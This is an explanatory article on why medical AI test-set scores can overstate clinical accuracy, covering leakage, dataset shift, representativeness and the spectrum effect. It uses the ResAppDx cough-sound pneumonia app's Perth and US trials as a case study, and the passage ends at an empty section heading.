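# Test-set accuracy and clinical reliability: how unrepresentative data makes medical AI fail

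## What a test-set score measures

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes measurements from a patient, such as a chest X-ray or a recorded cough, and estimates whether the patient has a given disease. Developers now build most of these programs with supervised machine learning. They collect examples from patients whom doctors have already diagnosed, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output matches those diagnoses as closely as possible. Before anyone relies on the model, the developers test it on other patients from the same collection and count how often it is right. How well that count predicts the model's accuracy in a clinic depends on where the patients came from and how strictly the developers kept the test patients separate from the training patients.

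### Training, tuning and testing

Researchers usually divide a dataset into parts for training, tuning and testing a model. *Sounds of COVID-19* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that detects COVID-19 from breathing, coughs and speech that volunteers recorded on their own devices. The researchers split 800 people into a training set, on which the algorithm fitted the model's parameters, and a tuning set, on which they compared settings that the algorithm does not fit itself and kept the best. Another 200 people, half of them positive, formed the held-out test set, which is used only to score the finished model.

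Machine-learning researchers often call the tuning set the "validation set". This can be confusing because in medical-device regulation, validation means showing that a product meets the needs of its intended use. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a body of national regulators, repeats a warning about these two meanings in its draft guide, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026).

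Developers need a separate test set because a flexible model can overfit, meaning that it fits accidental details of its training cases and so scores better on them than on new ones. Scores on the tuning cases also overstate its performance, though less, because a developer who tries fifty settings and keeps the best-scoring one has selected partly for luck. *A multiple testing framework for diagnostic accuracy studies with co-primary endpoints* (2019) treats both groups as "learning data" and calls performance on them a generally bad indicator of true performance.

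### Leakage, and why the split must be by patient

Holding cases back for testing works only if no information about them reaches the model during development. When some does, this is called leakage, and it makes the score less reliable. According to *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), the most common kind in medical imaging occurs when developers have several images of each patient and split the data by image rather than by patient, so that images of the same person end up in both the training and test sets.

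Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, use an imaginary example to show how splitting data by record inflates accuracy. A model diagnoses Parkinson's disease from the walking speed of four people, each of whom contributes ten records. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. If the split is by record, the training set contains other records from the slow healthy walker, all at 0.4 and labelled healthy. The model can then classify that walker's test records by recognising the person, which is easy, without recognising the disease, and accuracy reaches 100%. If the split is by person, the model has no training records from the slow healthy walker or the fast patient when it is tested on them, so it has no basis for classifying them, and accuracy drops to about 50%.

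The same thing happens with real recordings. Saeb and colleagues took phone motion data from 30 people doing six everyday activities and trained a classifier to identify the activity. When they split the data by record, the error rate was 2% even with only two people in the dataset. When they split it by person, the error rate was 27% with two people and levelled off at around 7% with all 30 people and a larger share of the data used for training. In a simulation where they could compute the true error on new people, splitting by person gave a close estimate, while splitting by record greatly underestimated the error. They also reviewed published studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and almost half had split by record.

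Han and colleagues tested their model with and without deliberate data leakage. When no one appeared in both the training and test sets, the model detected 65% of infected people and cleared 69% of uninfected people. When they shuffled the recordings so that some people appeared in both sets, the figures for those people were 84% and 78%.

The inflation is sometimes smaller. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) trained four neural networks on a public collection of 3,064 brain-scan slices from 233 patients, once with each patient's slices kept together in either the training or the test set, and once with slices assigned freely. Free assignment raised balanced accuracy (the average share correct across three tumour types) by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points. For one network, this removed most of the measured errors, lowering the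 error rate from 6.1% to 1.8%. Li and Oluwadare caution that the two splits also differ in which slices they train and test on, so the gap does not isolate the effect of patient overlap. Such overlap is nonetheless widespread in work on these scans. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a popular repackaging of the collection and could trace 201 of its 1,600 test images to their source. Of those 201, 192 had another slice from the same patient in the training set.

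Splitting the data by patient prevents the main form of leakage, but smaller ones remain. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022), a study of eye scans, lists tuning, normalisation and augmentation as other routes. Normalisation causes leakage if developers subtract an average brightness from every image and calculate that average from the whole dataset, including the test images. Augmentation causes it if they make rotated copies of each image before splitting the data. In *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), the regulators' forum IMDRF also asks developers to consider whether training and test data are dependent through sites and data acquisition, as well as through patients. A random split by patient still puts images from the same hospital and the same scanner in both sets.

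### The accuracy measures

Suppose a pneumonia model has been through all this properly and its held-out test set contains 200 patients. The numbers here are invented.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 52 | 28 | 80 |
| Model clears | 8 | 112 | 120 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The reference standard is the diagnosis used to assign each patient to a column of the table. It might be a panel's verdict or a radiologist's reading of a chest X-ray. Any errors in it carry over to the rest of the table.

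Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 52 of 60, or 87%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 112 of 140, or 80%. When the reference standard is fallible, the same calculations are called positive and negative percent agreement (PPA and NPA). Prevalence is the share of tested patients who have the disease, here 60 of 200, or 30%.

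Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease, which in the table's top row is 52 of 80, or 65%. A doctor with a positive result cares most about this number. The 65% applies to a group in which 30% are ill; where the disease is rarer, the same sensitivity and specificity give a lower PPV. Machine-learning papers call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision" (*Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, 2026).

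Most models output a score between 0 and 1, and the table depends on the threshold the developers choose for flagging a case. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) doesn't depend on that threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased patient higher than a randomly chosen non-diseased one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. If three patients with pneumonia score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one diseased and one non-diseased patient. The model orders every pair correctly except 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

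### What the score estimates

Let X be everything the model receives about a patient, and let Y be the patient's true status, 1 for diseased and 0 for not. The dataset is a sample from a joint distribution P(X,Y), which describes how often findings, disease, and the two together occur in a particular population. For a model f, sensitivity is P(f(X)=1 | Y=1) and specificity is P(f(X)=0 | Y=0). Accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by prevalence. In the table it is 0.30 × 0.867 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.82, which matches the 164 correct answers out of 200.

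When a dataset is split randomly by patient, the training and test patients come from the same distribution, P(X,Y). The test-set score then estimates the model's average performance on new cases from that distribution. This is useful because it rules out memorisation. But using the score to predict performance in a clinic assumes that the clinic's patients follow the same distribution. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, note that classical machine-learning theory assumes identical distributions and that real-world practice breaks this assumption.

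The 69% specificity that Han and colleagues reported is an average of 85% among uninfected people without symptoms and 56% among uninfected people with symptoms. For a service that tested only people with symptoms, the relevant figure would be 56%.

A test-set score also depends on chance. With 52 of 60 cases detected, the estimated sensitivity is 87%, but another 60 cases from the same source might have given 48 or 56. The standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 60), about 4.4 percentage points, and an exact 95% interval runs from about 75% to 94%. Estimates for small subgroups are much less precise. Among infected people without symptoms, Han and colleagues estimated sensitivity at 50%, with an interval from 25% to 76%. The relevant sample size is the number of patients, not images, because slices from one brain resemble each other. Li and Oluwadare therefore computed their intervals by resampling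 patients.

More test cases narrow the interval. If the model had detected 520 of 600 cases, the estimate would still be 87%, with an interval of about 84% to 89%. But if the true sensitivity in the clinic is 70%, because people arrive there earlier in their illness, neither interval includes it. The 540 extra cases came from the same hospital records as the first 60, so they made the estimate for hospital patients more precise but did not reduce the 17-point gap between that estimate and the sensitivity in the clinic.

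### Dataset shift

That gap is an instance of dataset shift, which is any difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. The joint distribution P(X,Y) differs between the two. Since P(X,Y) equals both P(X) · P(Y|X) and P(Y) · P(X|Y), the three standard forms of shift are the simplest ways these factors can change. The main medical examples that follow come from Guan and colleagues.

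In covariate shift, the distribution of patients' findings, P(X), changes, but the probability of disease given those findings, P(Y|X), stays the same. This can happen when a hospital uses a model trained on elderly patients to assess younger ones. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that a new scanner can have a similar effect. Accuracy can still fall, because the model learned the link between findings and disease well only where it had plenty of examples.

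In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. An outbreak, for example, makes the disease more common but doesn't change how patients with or without it look. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one of these groups, and AUC compares scores between them, so a change in prevalence doesn't affect these metrics, though it does change PPV. (Roschewitz and colleagues describe P(Y|X) as fixed, but a change in prevalence with P(Y|X) fixed would be a covariate shift; the standard condition for label shift is a fixed P(X|Y).) This explains why AUC stayed between 0.69 and 0.71 when Han and colleagues cut the share of infected people in the test set from 50% to 20%, 10% and 5%, a result they found promising for real-world screening. They had resampled everyone from one pool, which keeps P(X|Y) fixed, so any change in AUC would be due to chance.

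Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of a diagnosis given a patient's findings. For example, new clinical guidelines can change the definition of a disease so that a patient who would have been considered healthy last year is now diagnosed as ill on the same findings. A model that made no errors under the old definition would then misclassify such patients.

These forms of shift rarely occur alone in clinics. An outbreak brings in more cases, milder cases, and healthy people worried about a cough, so P(Y) and P(X|Y) change together. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024) instead classifies shifts by where they arise. Institutional shift occurs when a model is moved to a new hospital, and operational shift occurs when the same hospital changes over time.

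### Representative of whom

The common advice for avoiding dataset shift is to use representative data, which match the target population in their mix of patients, diseases, severity and recording conditions. The target population is the patients for whom the developers intend the model, in the setting where it will be used. Whether a dataset is representative therefore depends on its use. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* (Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani, 2025) compares several competing definitions and also concludes that representativeness is relational. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* gives the example of gum-disease patients from a specialist clinic, who do not represent all adults. These patients may still represent the clinic's next hundred patients very well.

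A developer may deliberately include more patients of a rare kind in the training data than the target mix contains, so that the model has enough examples to learn from. Sikorski and colleagues similarly allow that a skewed sample can be more informative about how an effect varies. But a test score averaged over a different mix does not measure average performance on the target mix unless the developer knows that mix and reweights the results to match it.

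A dataset can meet many people's standard of representativeness, by matching the national census to the percentage point on age, sex, ethnicity and region, and still be unrepresentative for its intended use. This would happen if every patient in it had been in a hospital bed and the developers wanted a model for walk-in clinics. Patients are admitted because they are breathless, frail or short of oxygen, so the dataset is a sample from P(X,Y | admitted), while the clinic's patients will come from P(X,Y | walked in). The dataset's pneumonia cases are the severe ones, and its patients without pneumonia have heart failure or bad asthma, whereas the clinic's have colds. Matching on age and sex does not correct these differences. The *Dictionary of Epidemiology*, quoted by Sikorski and colleagues, warns against assuming that a sample is representative on unchecked factors because it is representative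 on the checked ones.

Random selection would not help either, because a random sample from the admissions register still contains only admitted patients. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* makes the general point that random sampling is neither necessary nor sufficient for findings to apply to a target population.

Matching the data to the census can even do harm. Hospital patients are older than the public, so forcing the ages to fit the census would make the data less representative for a model meant for hospital wards. The data should match the intended patients in whatever alters their measurements or the link between those measurements and the disease. In its draft, IMDRF therefore asks for demographics together with disease conditions, in both cases and controls, and for the equipment and collection sites relevant to the intended use. ResAppDx, a phone app that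 diagnoses pneumonia from cough sounds, was studied in different settings. Most patients in its Australian study were hospital inpatients, while most in its American study were outpatients or emergency patients.

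## The cough-sound pneumonia app in hospital and outpatient studies

ResApp Health, a company in Brisbane, developed ResAppDx using algorithms invented at the University of Queensland by a team led by Udantha Abeyratne, the company's chief scientist. The team reasoned that during a cough an open column of air connects the lungs to the outside. That column carries a wider range of frequencies than the chest wall, through which a doctor listens with a stethoscope. Narrowed airways or fluid in the lungs should change the sound, and software trained on enough coughs might detect the change.

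### From a cough to a diagnosis

Porter, Abeyratne and colleagues (2019) describe the method in *A prospective multicentre study testing the diagnostic accuracy of an automated cough...*. A nurse holds an iPhone 25 to 50 cm from the child's mouth and records at least five coughs. A neural network then separates the coughs from talking, crying, footsteps and medical device noise. The developers trained it on sounds that people had labelled by hand as cough or not cough.

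For each cough, the software then computes a set of numbers, including mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which engineers also use in speech recognition. To get the MFCCs, it cuts the sound into short frames and measures the energy in frequency bands that are narrow at low pitch and wide at high pitch, roughly as in human hearing. It takes the logarithm of each band's energy and compresses the results into about a dozen coefficients. These describe the broad shape of the sound's spectrum, which depends on the airway the sound came through, and leave out most of the fine detail.

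The numbers go into a separate neural network for each disease, so the app can report both bronchiolitis and pneumonia in the same child. The developers also gave the models up to five symptoms that a parent can report: fever, runny nose, audible wheeze, hoarse voice and the number of days the child has been ill. For each disease, they picked the combination that best balanced positive against negative percent agreement. The user sees a yes or a no for each disease.

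The developers trained the app on recordings from 852 children at two hospitals in Perth, Western Australia, collected from March 2015 to December 2016. Only 72 of these children had pneumonia, while 193 had asthma or a similar wheezing illness. While designing the models, the developers repeatedly trained on every child but one and tested on the child left out. This kept any child from appearing in both the training and test data, the overlap that inflated the scores in Saeb and colleagues' examples.

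### The Perth study

Between December 2016 and August 2018, Porter and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on 585 new children, aged from 29 days to 12 years, at the same two hospitals. They recruited 62.7% of them from inpatient wards. Another 30.1% were emergency patients only, and 4.8% came from ambulatory care units, which treat less urgent cases without admitting them. (For the remaining 2.4% nobody had noted the setting.)

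For the reference standard, two paediatricians separately reviewed each child's records, including any X-rays, and a third decided when they disagreed. They diagnosed pneumonia only when the signs pointed to one area of the lung and no generalised illness, such as asthma or bronchiolitis, explained them. They finished before anyone ran the app, and the person who ran it had not helped develop it.

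The app agreed with the panel on 87% of the 60 children with pneumonia (95% interval 75% to 94%) and on 85% of the 509 without it (82% to 88%). Agreement was higher for asthma, at 97% and 91%, though Porter and colleagues had left out 55 children whose wheeze had already cleared after treatment.

The 85% is an average across two age groups. The app correctly ruled out pneumonia in 97% of the children under two who didn't have it, and in 80% of the older children who didn't.

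This was a careful held-out test. The children were new, the diagnoses were blinded, and the recordings came from real wards with real background noise. But the same hospitals had supplied the training data, so it was not external validation, and only 28 of the children came from ambulatory care. If pneumonia was as common among them as in the whole group, about three of them had it, which is far too few to estimate how well the app detects pneumonia in such patients. Porter and colleagues noted that their patients were probably sicker than those in ambulatory care and called for separate evaluation in community and telehealth use.

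Muoio reports in *ResApp announces strong results from Australian pediatric trial of respiratory diagnostic tool* that the company's chief executive, Tony Keating, planned to base applications for European and Australian approval on the study and saw telehealth as a particular market. But the study did not include any patients at home, where telehealth doctors would see them.

### The 2017 US trial

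ResApp Health began its first American trial, SMARTCOUGH-C, before the Perth results were in. The trial opened in December 2016, according to a copy of the trial registry at Syfrah (2016), just as the Perth researchers were moving from training to testing. Massachusetts General Hospital, the Cleveland Clinic and Texas Children's Hospital enrolled 1,245 children, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *Diagnosing Respiratory Disease in Children Using Cough Sounds (SMARTCOUGH-C)*.

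The company missed its target of more than 75% positive and negative agreement for pneumonia and five other conditions. In every disease, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval fell below 75%, according to BiotechDispatch's *ResApp reports preliminary top-line results from SMARTCOUGH-C study*. The best result was for bronchiolitis, at 80% and 95%, but too few bronchiolitis patients remained after the company removed the obviously faulty recordings.

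The preliminary figures for this trial differ from those published later. In *ResApp blames data collection problems for failure of Smartcough-C trial*, Comstock gives preliminary results ranging from 36% positive agreement for asthma to 95% negative agreement for bronchiolitis. In the later figures, positive agreement ranges from 47% to 89%. The company had not yet reviewed the cases individually when it released the preliminary figures, so later exclusions may explain the difference.

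The company blamed the way hospital staff had collected the data. Staff had treated many children before recording them, contrary to instructions. Many recordings also contained a second person's cough or too much background noise. These explanations are plausible, since a child who has just had an inhaler may no longer wheeze, and the app cannot identify whose cough it is analysing.

As a further explanation, Abeyratne said the data offered "a valuable insight into the recruited US population and into US diagnosis practices", and he proposed retraining the algorithms on them to capture such differences. That retraining would not have been needed if poor recordings had been the only problem. Comstock also mentions that the company had to enlarge the trial in April because pneumonia was unseasonably rare among the children recruited. This was an early sign that the American children differed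 from the Australian ones, or at least from what the company expected.

### The 2018 US trial

ResApp Health ran a second trial, SMARTCOUGH-C-2, at the same three hospitals and tried to remove the recording faults. According to MedCity News, data collectors were to switch off the television before recording, start again if someone else coughed, and explain to the emergency doctors at the start of a shift what the study needed. If the trial went well, the company planned to apply again to the US Food and Drug Administration.

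Moschovis, Sampayo and colleagues (2019) reported the results in a conference abstract, *A Cough Analysis Smartphone Application for Diagnosis of Acute Respiratory Illnesses in Children*. They enrolled 1,468 children, and the software could analyse coughs from 1,251 of them. The patient mix was almost the reverse of that in Perth, with 30% from outpatient clinics, 19% from urgent care, 45% from emergency departments and 6% from inpatient wards.

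For pneumonia, the app had a sensitivity of 63.0%, a specificity of 61.9% and an AUC of 0.63. The confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity don't overlap those from Perth, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, although the two sensitivity intervals come within about three points of each other. The width of the new sensitivity interval corresponds to about 100 children with pneumonia, compared with 60 in Perth.

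| | Perth study | 2017 US trial | 2018 US trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 585 analysed | 1,245 enrolled | 1,468 enrolled, 1,251 analysed |
| Hospitals | Two, both of which supplied the training data | Three | The same three as in 2017 |
| Inpatient wards | 62.7% | Not reported | 6% |
| Emergency department | 30.1% | Not reported | 45% |
| Clinics, urgent or ambulatory care | 4.8% | Not reported | 49% |
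| Pneumonia: sensitivity or PPA | 87% (75–94) | Lower end of interval under 75% | 63.0% (52.8–72.4) |
| Pneumonia: specificity or NPA | 85% (82–88) | Lower end of interval under 75% | 61.9% (59.0–64.7) |
| Pneumonia: AUC | Not reported | Not reported | 0.63 (0.58–0.67) |
| Symptoms entered | Fever, runny nose, wheeze, hoarse voice, days ill | Not reported | Fever, runny nose, wheeze, days ill, age |

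Likelihood ratios show how much less informative the app's answers were in 2018. The positive likelihood ratio, sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), is the factor by which a "yes" multiplies the odds of disease. Moschovis and colleagues report 1.65 for pneumonia, while the Perth figures give about 5.8. A "no" should lower the odds, and it multiplied them by 0.60 in the US trial and by about 0.16 in Perth.

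A badly placed threshold could not have caused this by itself. If the app had merely been too cautious for American children, its sensitivity would have gone up as its specificity went down. Both fell, by 24 and 23 percentage points, which means that the score separated sick from well children less cleanly than before. (The AUC adds little to this. For all five diseases in the abstract it lies within 0.01 of the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is what AUC comes to when a test gives only a yes or a no.)

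The app's accuracy fell most for pneumonia, but it also fell for the other diseases. Sensitivity for asthma fell from 97% to 71%, while specificity fell only from 91% to 86%. For bronchiolitis the decline was mainly in specificity, from 81% to 60%. Accuracy fell less for the broad category of lower respiratory disease, with sensitivity of 73% and specificity of 77%, compared with 83% and 82% in Perth.

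Peter Moschovis, who led the trial, and his colleagues called the performance moderate and placed it within the reported range of chest X-rays and rapid viral tests. "Moderate" is fair for the 86% specificity for asthma but generous for the pneumonia results. Keating suggested that different clinical practice in the two countries might have contributed to the results. Investors took a harsher view. Nicholas reports in *ResApp Health bounces back with 'positive top-line results' in adult respiratory disease study* that the company's shares opened at 22 cents on 29 October 2018 and touched 9 cents the next day. Pneumonia specialists have since used the lower figures. When Moschovis and his collaborators planned a new collection of children's coughs, Stop Pneumonia's *BREATH* (2024), they assumed a sensitivity and specificity of about 65% each.

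### What else changed between Perth and the United States

These studies can't establish whether the app failed because the patients were no longer inpatients, since much else changed at the same time. The change in patients may be the reason, and the next section explains how a different patient mix can lower both sensitivity and specificity.

The definition of pneumonia can differ between studies. The Perth panel required signs in one area of the lung and excluded generalised illness. For the 2018 US trial, the registry entry copied by MedPath lists several comparisons, including one that combines clinical pneumonia with a World Health Organization standard for reading chest X-rays. Porter and colleagues avoided relying on that standard because many children with bronchiolitis caused by a common virus have X-rays that meet it. A wheezing two-year-old with a dense patch on the X-ray could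 therefore count as a non-case in Perth and a case in Boston. If the app gave the same answer in both places, one of those answers would be counted as wrong. This would be concept shift, and it could occur even if the two hospitals had admitted identical children.

The app was probably different too. The American version took the child's age as an input and did not ask about a hoarse voice. After the 2017 trial, Abeyratne wanted to retrain the algorithms on the US recordings, but it is unclear from the 2019 abstract whether he did. If he did, the model was already somewhat adapted to American patients, and the original Perth version might have done worse.

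Recording differed too. In Perth a specialist research nurse made the recordings, and about 4% of the sound files were unusable. In the 2018 trial 15% of the enrolled children had no analysable coughs, despite the new instructions. The US hospitals also recruited only children who had fallen ill in the previous 14 days, and recruited inpatients only within 24 hours of admission, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Diagnosing Respiratory Disease in Children Using Cough Sounds 2 (SMARTCOUGH-C-2)*. The Perth criteria had neither limit, so a child there might have been recorded later in the illness.

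Age is the only difference whose effect can be bounded from the published figures. The American children were older, averaging 5.8 years against about 4.4 in Perth, and the app had cleared fewer of the older children in Perth. But among Perth children aged two and over, it reached 85% positive and 80% negative agreement. Even if no child in the US trial had been under two, age would account for about 5 of the 23 points lost in specificity and 2 of the 24 lost in sensitivity.

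A breakdown by care setting would help to do the same for patient mix, but neither Porter and colleagues nor Moschovis and colleagues give one, and no later publication appears to either. Without it, even a very strong version of the patient-mix explanation fits the totals. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the app correctly cleared 95% of inpatients without pneumonia, 70% of emergency patients without it and 51% of those in clinics and urgent care, in both countries. If children without pneumonia were spread across the settings like the rest, overall specificity would be 85% with the Perth mix and 62% with the American mix, matching the observed values. The example shows only that setting could account for the whole fall in specificity. In that case, the app would have done little better than chance at clearing children without pneumonia in clinics and urgent care.

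The most useful comparison would be between emergency patients in the two countries, with 176 emergency-only children in Perth and roughly 660 in the US trial. If the app did equally well on both groups, the other settings would probably explain the difference between the studies' results. If it did much worse on the Americans, then country, case definition, software or recording practice must have mattered, or the emergency departments saw different children.

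The trials show that the accuracy Porter and colleagues measured in two hospitals did not predict the accuracy in three others. This conclusion is narrower than the table suggests, but it is still important because anyone who relied on the Perth figures to decide whether to use the app in Cleveland would have been badly misled, whatever the cause.

### The adult study

In *Diagnosing community-acquired pneumonia via a smartphone-based algorithm*, Porter, Brisbane and colleagues (2021) tested a version of the app for adolescents and adults on 322 people over 12 at a large general hospital in Western Australia. Community-acquired pneumonia is pneumonia caught outside hospital. The app combined five coughs with the patient's age and answers about fever, acute cough and productive cough. It again scored highly, with a PPA of 86.2%, an NPA of 86.5% and an AUC of 0.95.

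This study seems at first to be evidence against the idea that inpatients had made the app look more accurate than it was, since 122 of the 322 patients came from ambulatory care. The app's detection rate also differed little with severity. The researchers graded the pneumonia patients with CRB-65, a score based on confusion, breathing rate, blood pressure and age. The app flagged 57 of the 65 patients with a score of 0, who can usually stay at home, and 80 of the 94 with a score of 1 or 2. Porter and colleagues argued that their patients resembled those in general practice because the study had excluded people in severe respiratory distress.

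That is somewhat reassuring about sensitivity, but it has no bearing on specificity, which depends on the people who do not have pneumonia. A further analysis by Porter and colleagues is much less reassuring about specificity. When they scored only the patients with an acute cough (seven days or less), PPA rose to 92.5%, but NPA fell to 42.1% and AUC to 0.62.

Of the 322 patients, 171 had an acute cough. The percentages for this group are consistent with 133 people who had pneumonia, of whom the app flagged 123, and 38 who did not, of whom it cleared 16. In the full study, the app cleared 141 of the 163 people without pneumonia, so it must have cleared all 125 of those who had no acute cough but fewer than half of those who had one.

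Asking only "Have you had this cough for a week or less?" would have worked nearly as well as the app, without a sound recording. The question would have flagged 133 of the 159 pneumonia patients (84%) and cleared 125 of the 163 others (77%). This is partly because the reference standard counted an illness as pneumonia only if the respiratory symptoms were no more than seven days old and the patient had had a fever within the past week. The app also asked about acute cough and fever, so some of its agreement with the doctors came from this overlap.

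The 42% is uncertain, with an interval from 26% to 59%, and the interval for the AUC (0.30 to 0.95) is too wide to support any conclusion. But many people who contact a doctor about a chest infection have a new cough, and for a service that sees mainly such patients, the restricted analysis is a better guide than the headline figure. Pneumonia would also be much rarer in such a service. Porter and colleagues cite a rate of 5% to 12% among British primary-care patients with respiratory illness, whereas almost half the patients in their own study had it.

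The paper gives no separate accuracy for the 122 ambulatory patients. In a reply posted on the journal's website under the study's title, *Diagnosing community-acquired pneumonia via a smartphone-based algorithm* (2020), the writers objected that the study did not test use at home or by telemedicine, because everyone in it had come to the hospital in person. They added that if the app overdiagnosed pneumonia in people at home, doctors might prescribe unnecessary antibiotics. They also asked whether feeling feverish counted as fever, and whether the app would work on phones with other microphones.

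### An Indian outpatient pilot

In *Leveraging Cough Sounds to Optimize Chest X-Ray Usage in Low-Resource Settings*, Philip, Chawla and colleagues (2024) tried a different cough model on outpatients from the start. They recorded 967 coughs from 137 adults waiting for a chest X-ray at a hospital in Purnia, Bihar, India. They wanted to predict which patients would have abnormal X-rays, so that the others might not need one. The best of their three models, a logistic regression, had an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78. On average, it identified 61% of the patients with abnormal X-rays and correctly cleared 77% of those with normal ones.

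These figures are closer to the 2018 US results than to the Perth ones, but the study is too weak to show that outpatient coughs are harder to classify. Its target was an abnormal X-ray, which can result from an old scar as well as from pneumonia. The training set was tiny. Philip and colleagues had no held-out test set and used cross-validation instead, training on three quarters of the patients, testing on the remaining quarter and repeating this for each quarter. The reference standard was another AI program, made by Qure.ai, which helped to fund the study along with Hyfe, a cough-monitoring company.

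Even these outpatients were a selected group, because a doctor had already decided that each needed an X-ray. Of the X-rays, 36% were abnormal. Philip and colleagues expected a lower rate among people who walk into a primary-care clinic with a cough, and wanted further studies there.

### How the results entered the literature

A reader who looks up this field today may not find the American results. Abdelhalim, Osman and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Predictive Ability of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in Pediatric Respiratory Disease Diagnosis*. They found six eligible studies, with sensitivities from 82% to 94% and specificities from 71% to 91%, and concluded that such tools have high diagnostic potential. They rated the Perth study, the largest of the six, as having a low risk of bias in every category.

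The 2018 US trial had more than twice as many children, but Abdelhalim and colleagues excluded it because its results were published as a conference abstract. Reviews normally exclude abstracts because they give too little detail to check the methods properly. In this case the rule removed an external validation with poor results and kept the study at the developers' own hospitals. The reviewers named the lack of external validation as a weakness of the field, but they did not mention that the six studies are not very independent of one another. Abeyratne or Roneel Sharan co-wrote each of the six, and both also co-wrote the Perth study and the abstract on the US trial.

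Health Technology Wales' *TER198 ResAppDx EU* (2020), a report on the European version of the app, summarised the Perth study's agreement figures of 80% to 97% and noted that the study had not evaluated the level of agreement statistically.

### What became of the product

When the adult study appeared, Porter and colleagues reported that the platform had regulatory approval in Europe and Australia and was available on Australian telehealth services. So doctors could use it for patients at home, whom neither of the two Australian accuracy studies had included.

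The drug company Pfizer later took over ResApp, and Stop Pneumonia's 2024 proposal lists "ResApp/Pfizer" among the groups working on cough analysis. ResApp has also sponsored a study of a second version, ResAppDx v2.0, in adolescents and adults in the emergency departments of three British hospitals. The study had a target of 171 patients and used a panel of clinicians as the reference standard. The registry copy, MedPath's *A Study Evaluating the Use of ResAppDx v2.0*, marks it as completed but gives no results.

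## Severity and patient mix

In the Perth study, 63% of the children were inpatients, compared with 6% in the 2018 US trial. A difference like this can lower a model's accuracy even if the software, the doctors and the definition of the disease stay the same. Severe pneumonia is usually easier to detect than mild pneumonia, and among patients without pneumonia, the disease is easier to rule out in some than in others. Sensitivity and specificity are averages over these patients, so they change when the mix of patients changes.

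### The spectrum effect

Epidemiologists use the term "spectrum effect" for a change in a test's sensitivity or specificity caused by a change in the severity of the cases or the kind of non-cases tested. The idea goes back to 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a test can look better than it is unless researchers try it on a broad enough range of people with and without the disease. They thought broader testing might have prevented doctors' disappointment with two tests. One measured carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood protein that had seemed a promising sign of cancer, and the other used a dye, nitro-blue tetrazolium, to look for bacterial infection.

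Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why the effect arises. Many diseases come in degrees, and doctors diagnose them using a cutoff, such as a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L for diabetes. Because every measurement has some error, a person whose true level is 7.1 may well measure 6.9, while a person at 12 almost never will. Most mistakes therefore happen near the cutoff, and they are more common when more of the people tested are near it. In simulations where one person in five had the disease, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when everyone's values formed a single bell curve. When the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, they were 98% and 99%.

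*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) measured the effect in 366 adults at an emergency department and walk-in clinic, using the urine dipstick, a quick test for urinary tract infection. Before the test, doctors wrote down how likely they thought an infection was. Among the 107 patients whose estimated probability was above 50%, who had many typical symptoms, the dipstick's sensitivity was 92%. Among the other 259 it was 56%. This second figure is imprecise, with an upper confidence limit of 79%, but the comparison is much better controlled than the one between Perth and the United States, because both groups came to the same place and the same laboratory tested them against the same standard.

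The effect can be especially large in case-control studies, in which researchers recruit the sick and the healthy separately. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe such studies as comparing "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". They say developers still commonly use this design to first validate deep-learning models because it is convenient. Before the Perth study, the ResAppDx team had reported pilot results of 94% sensitivity and 88% specificity for distinguishing pneumonia from no disease, which should be easier than distinguishing it from other chest illnesses.

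In 1999, Lijmer and colleagues estimated how much this design inflates accuracy, using 184 studies of 218 tests. They compared diagnostic odds ratios. This ratio is the odds that a diseased person tests positive, divided by the odds that a non-diseased person does:

DOR = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] ÷ [(1 − specificity) / specificity]

Studies with a separate control group gave diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). A test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 75% has a diagnostic odds ratio of 9. Tripling that to 27 would make the test appear to have a sensitivity and specificity of 84%.

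ResAppDx's ratio for pneumonia was about 37 in Perth and 2.8 in the 2018 US trial, a thirteenfold difference. The Perth researchers recruited all their children in the same way, so their study did not have the case-control flaw. The fall was still much larger than the average that Lijmer and colleagues found for that flaw. Patient mix can have effects this large. Pavlou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times as high in studies of patients with symptoms as in studies of patients without symptoms.

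### Calculating the effect of a changed mix

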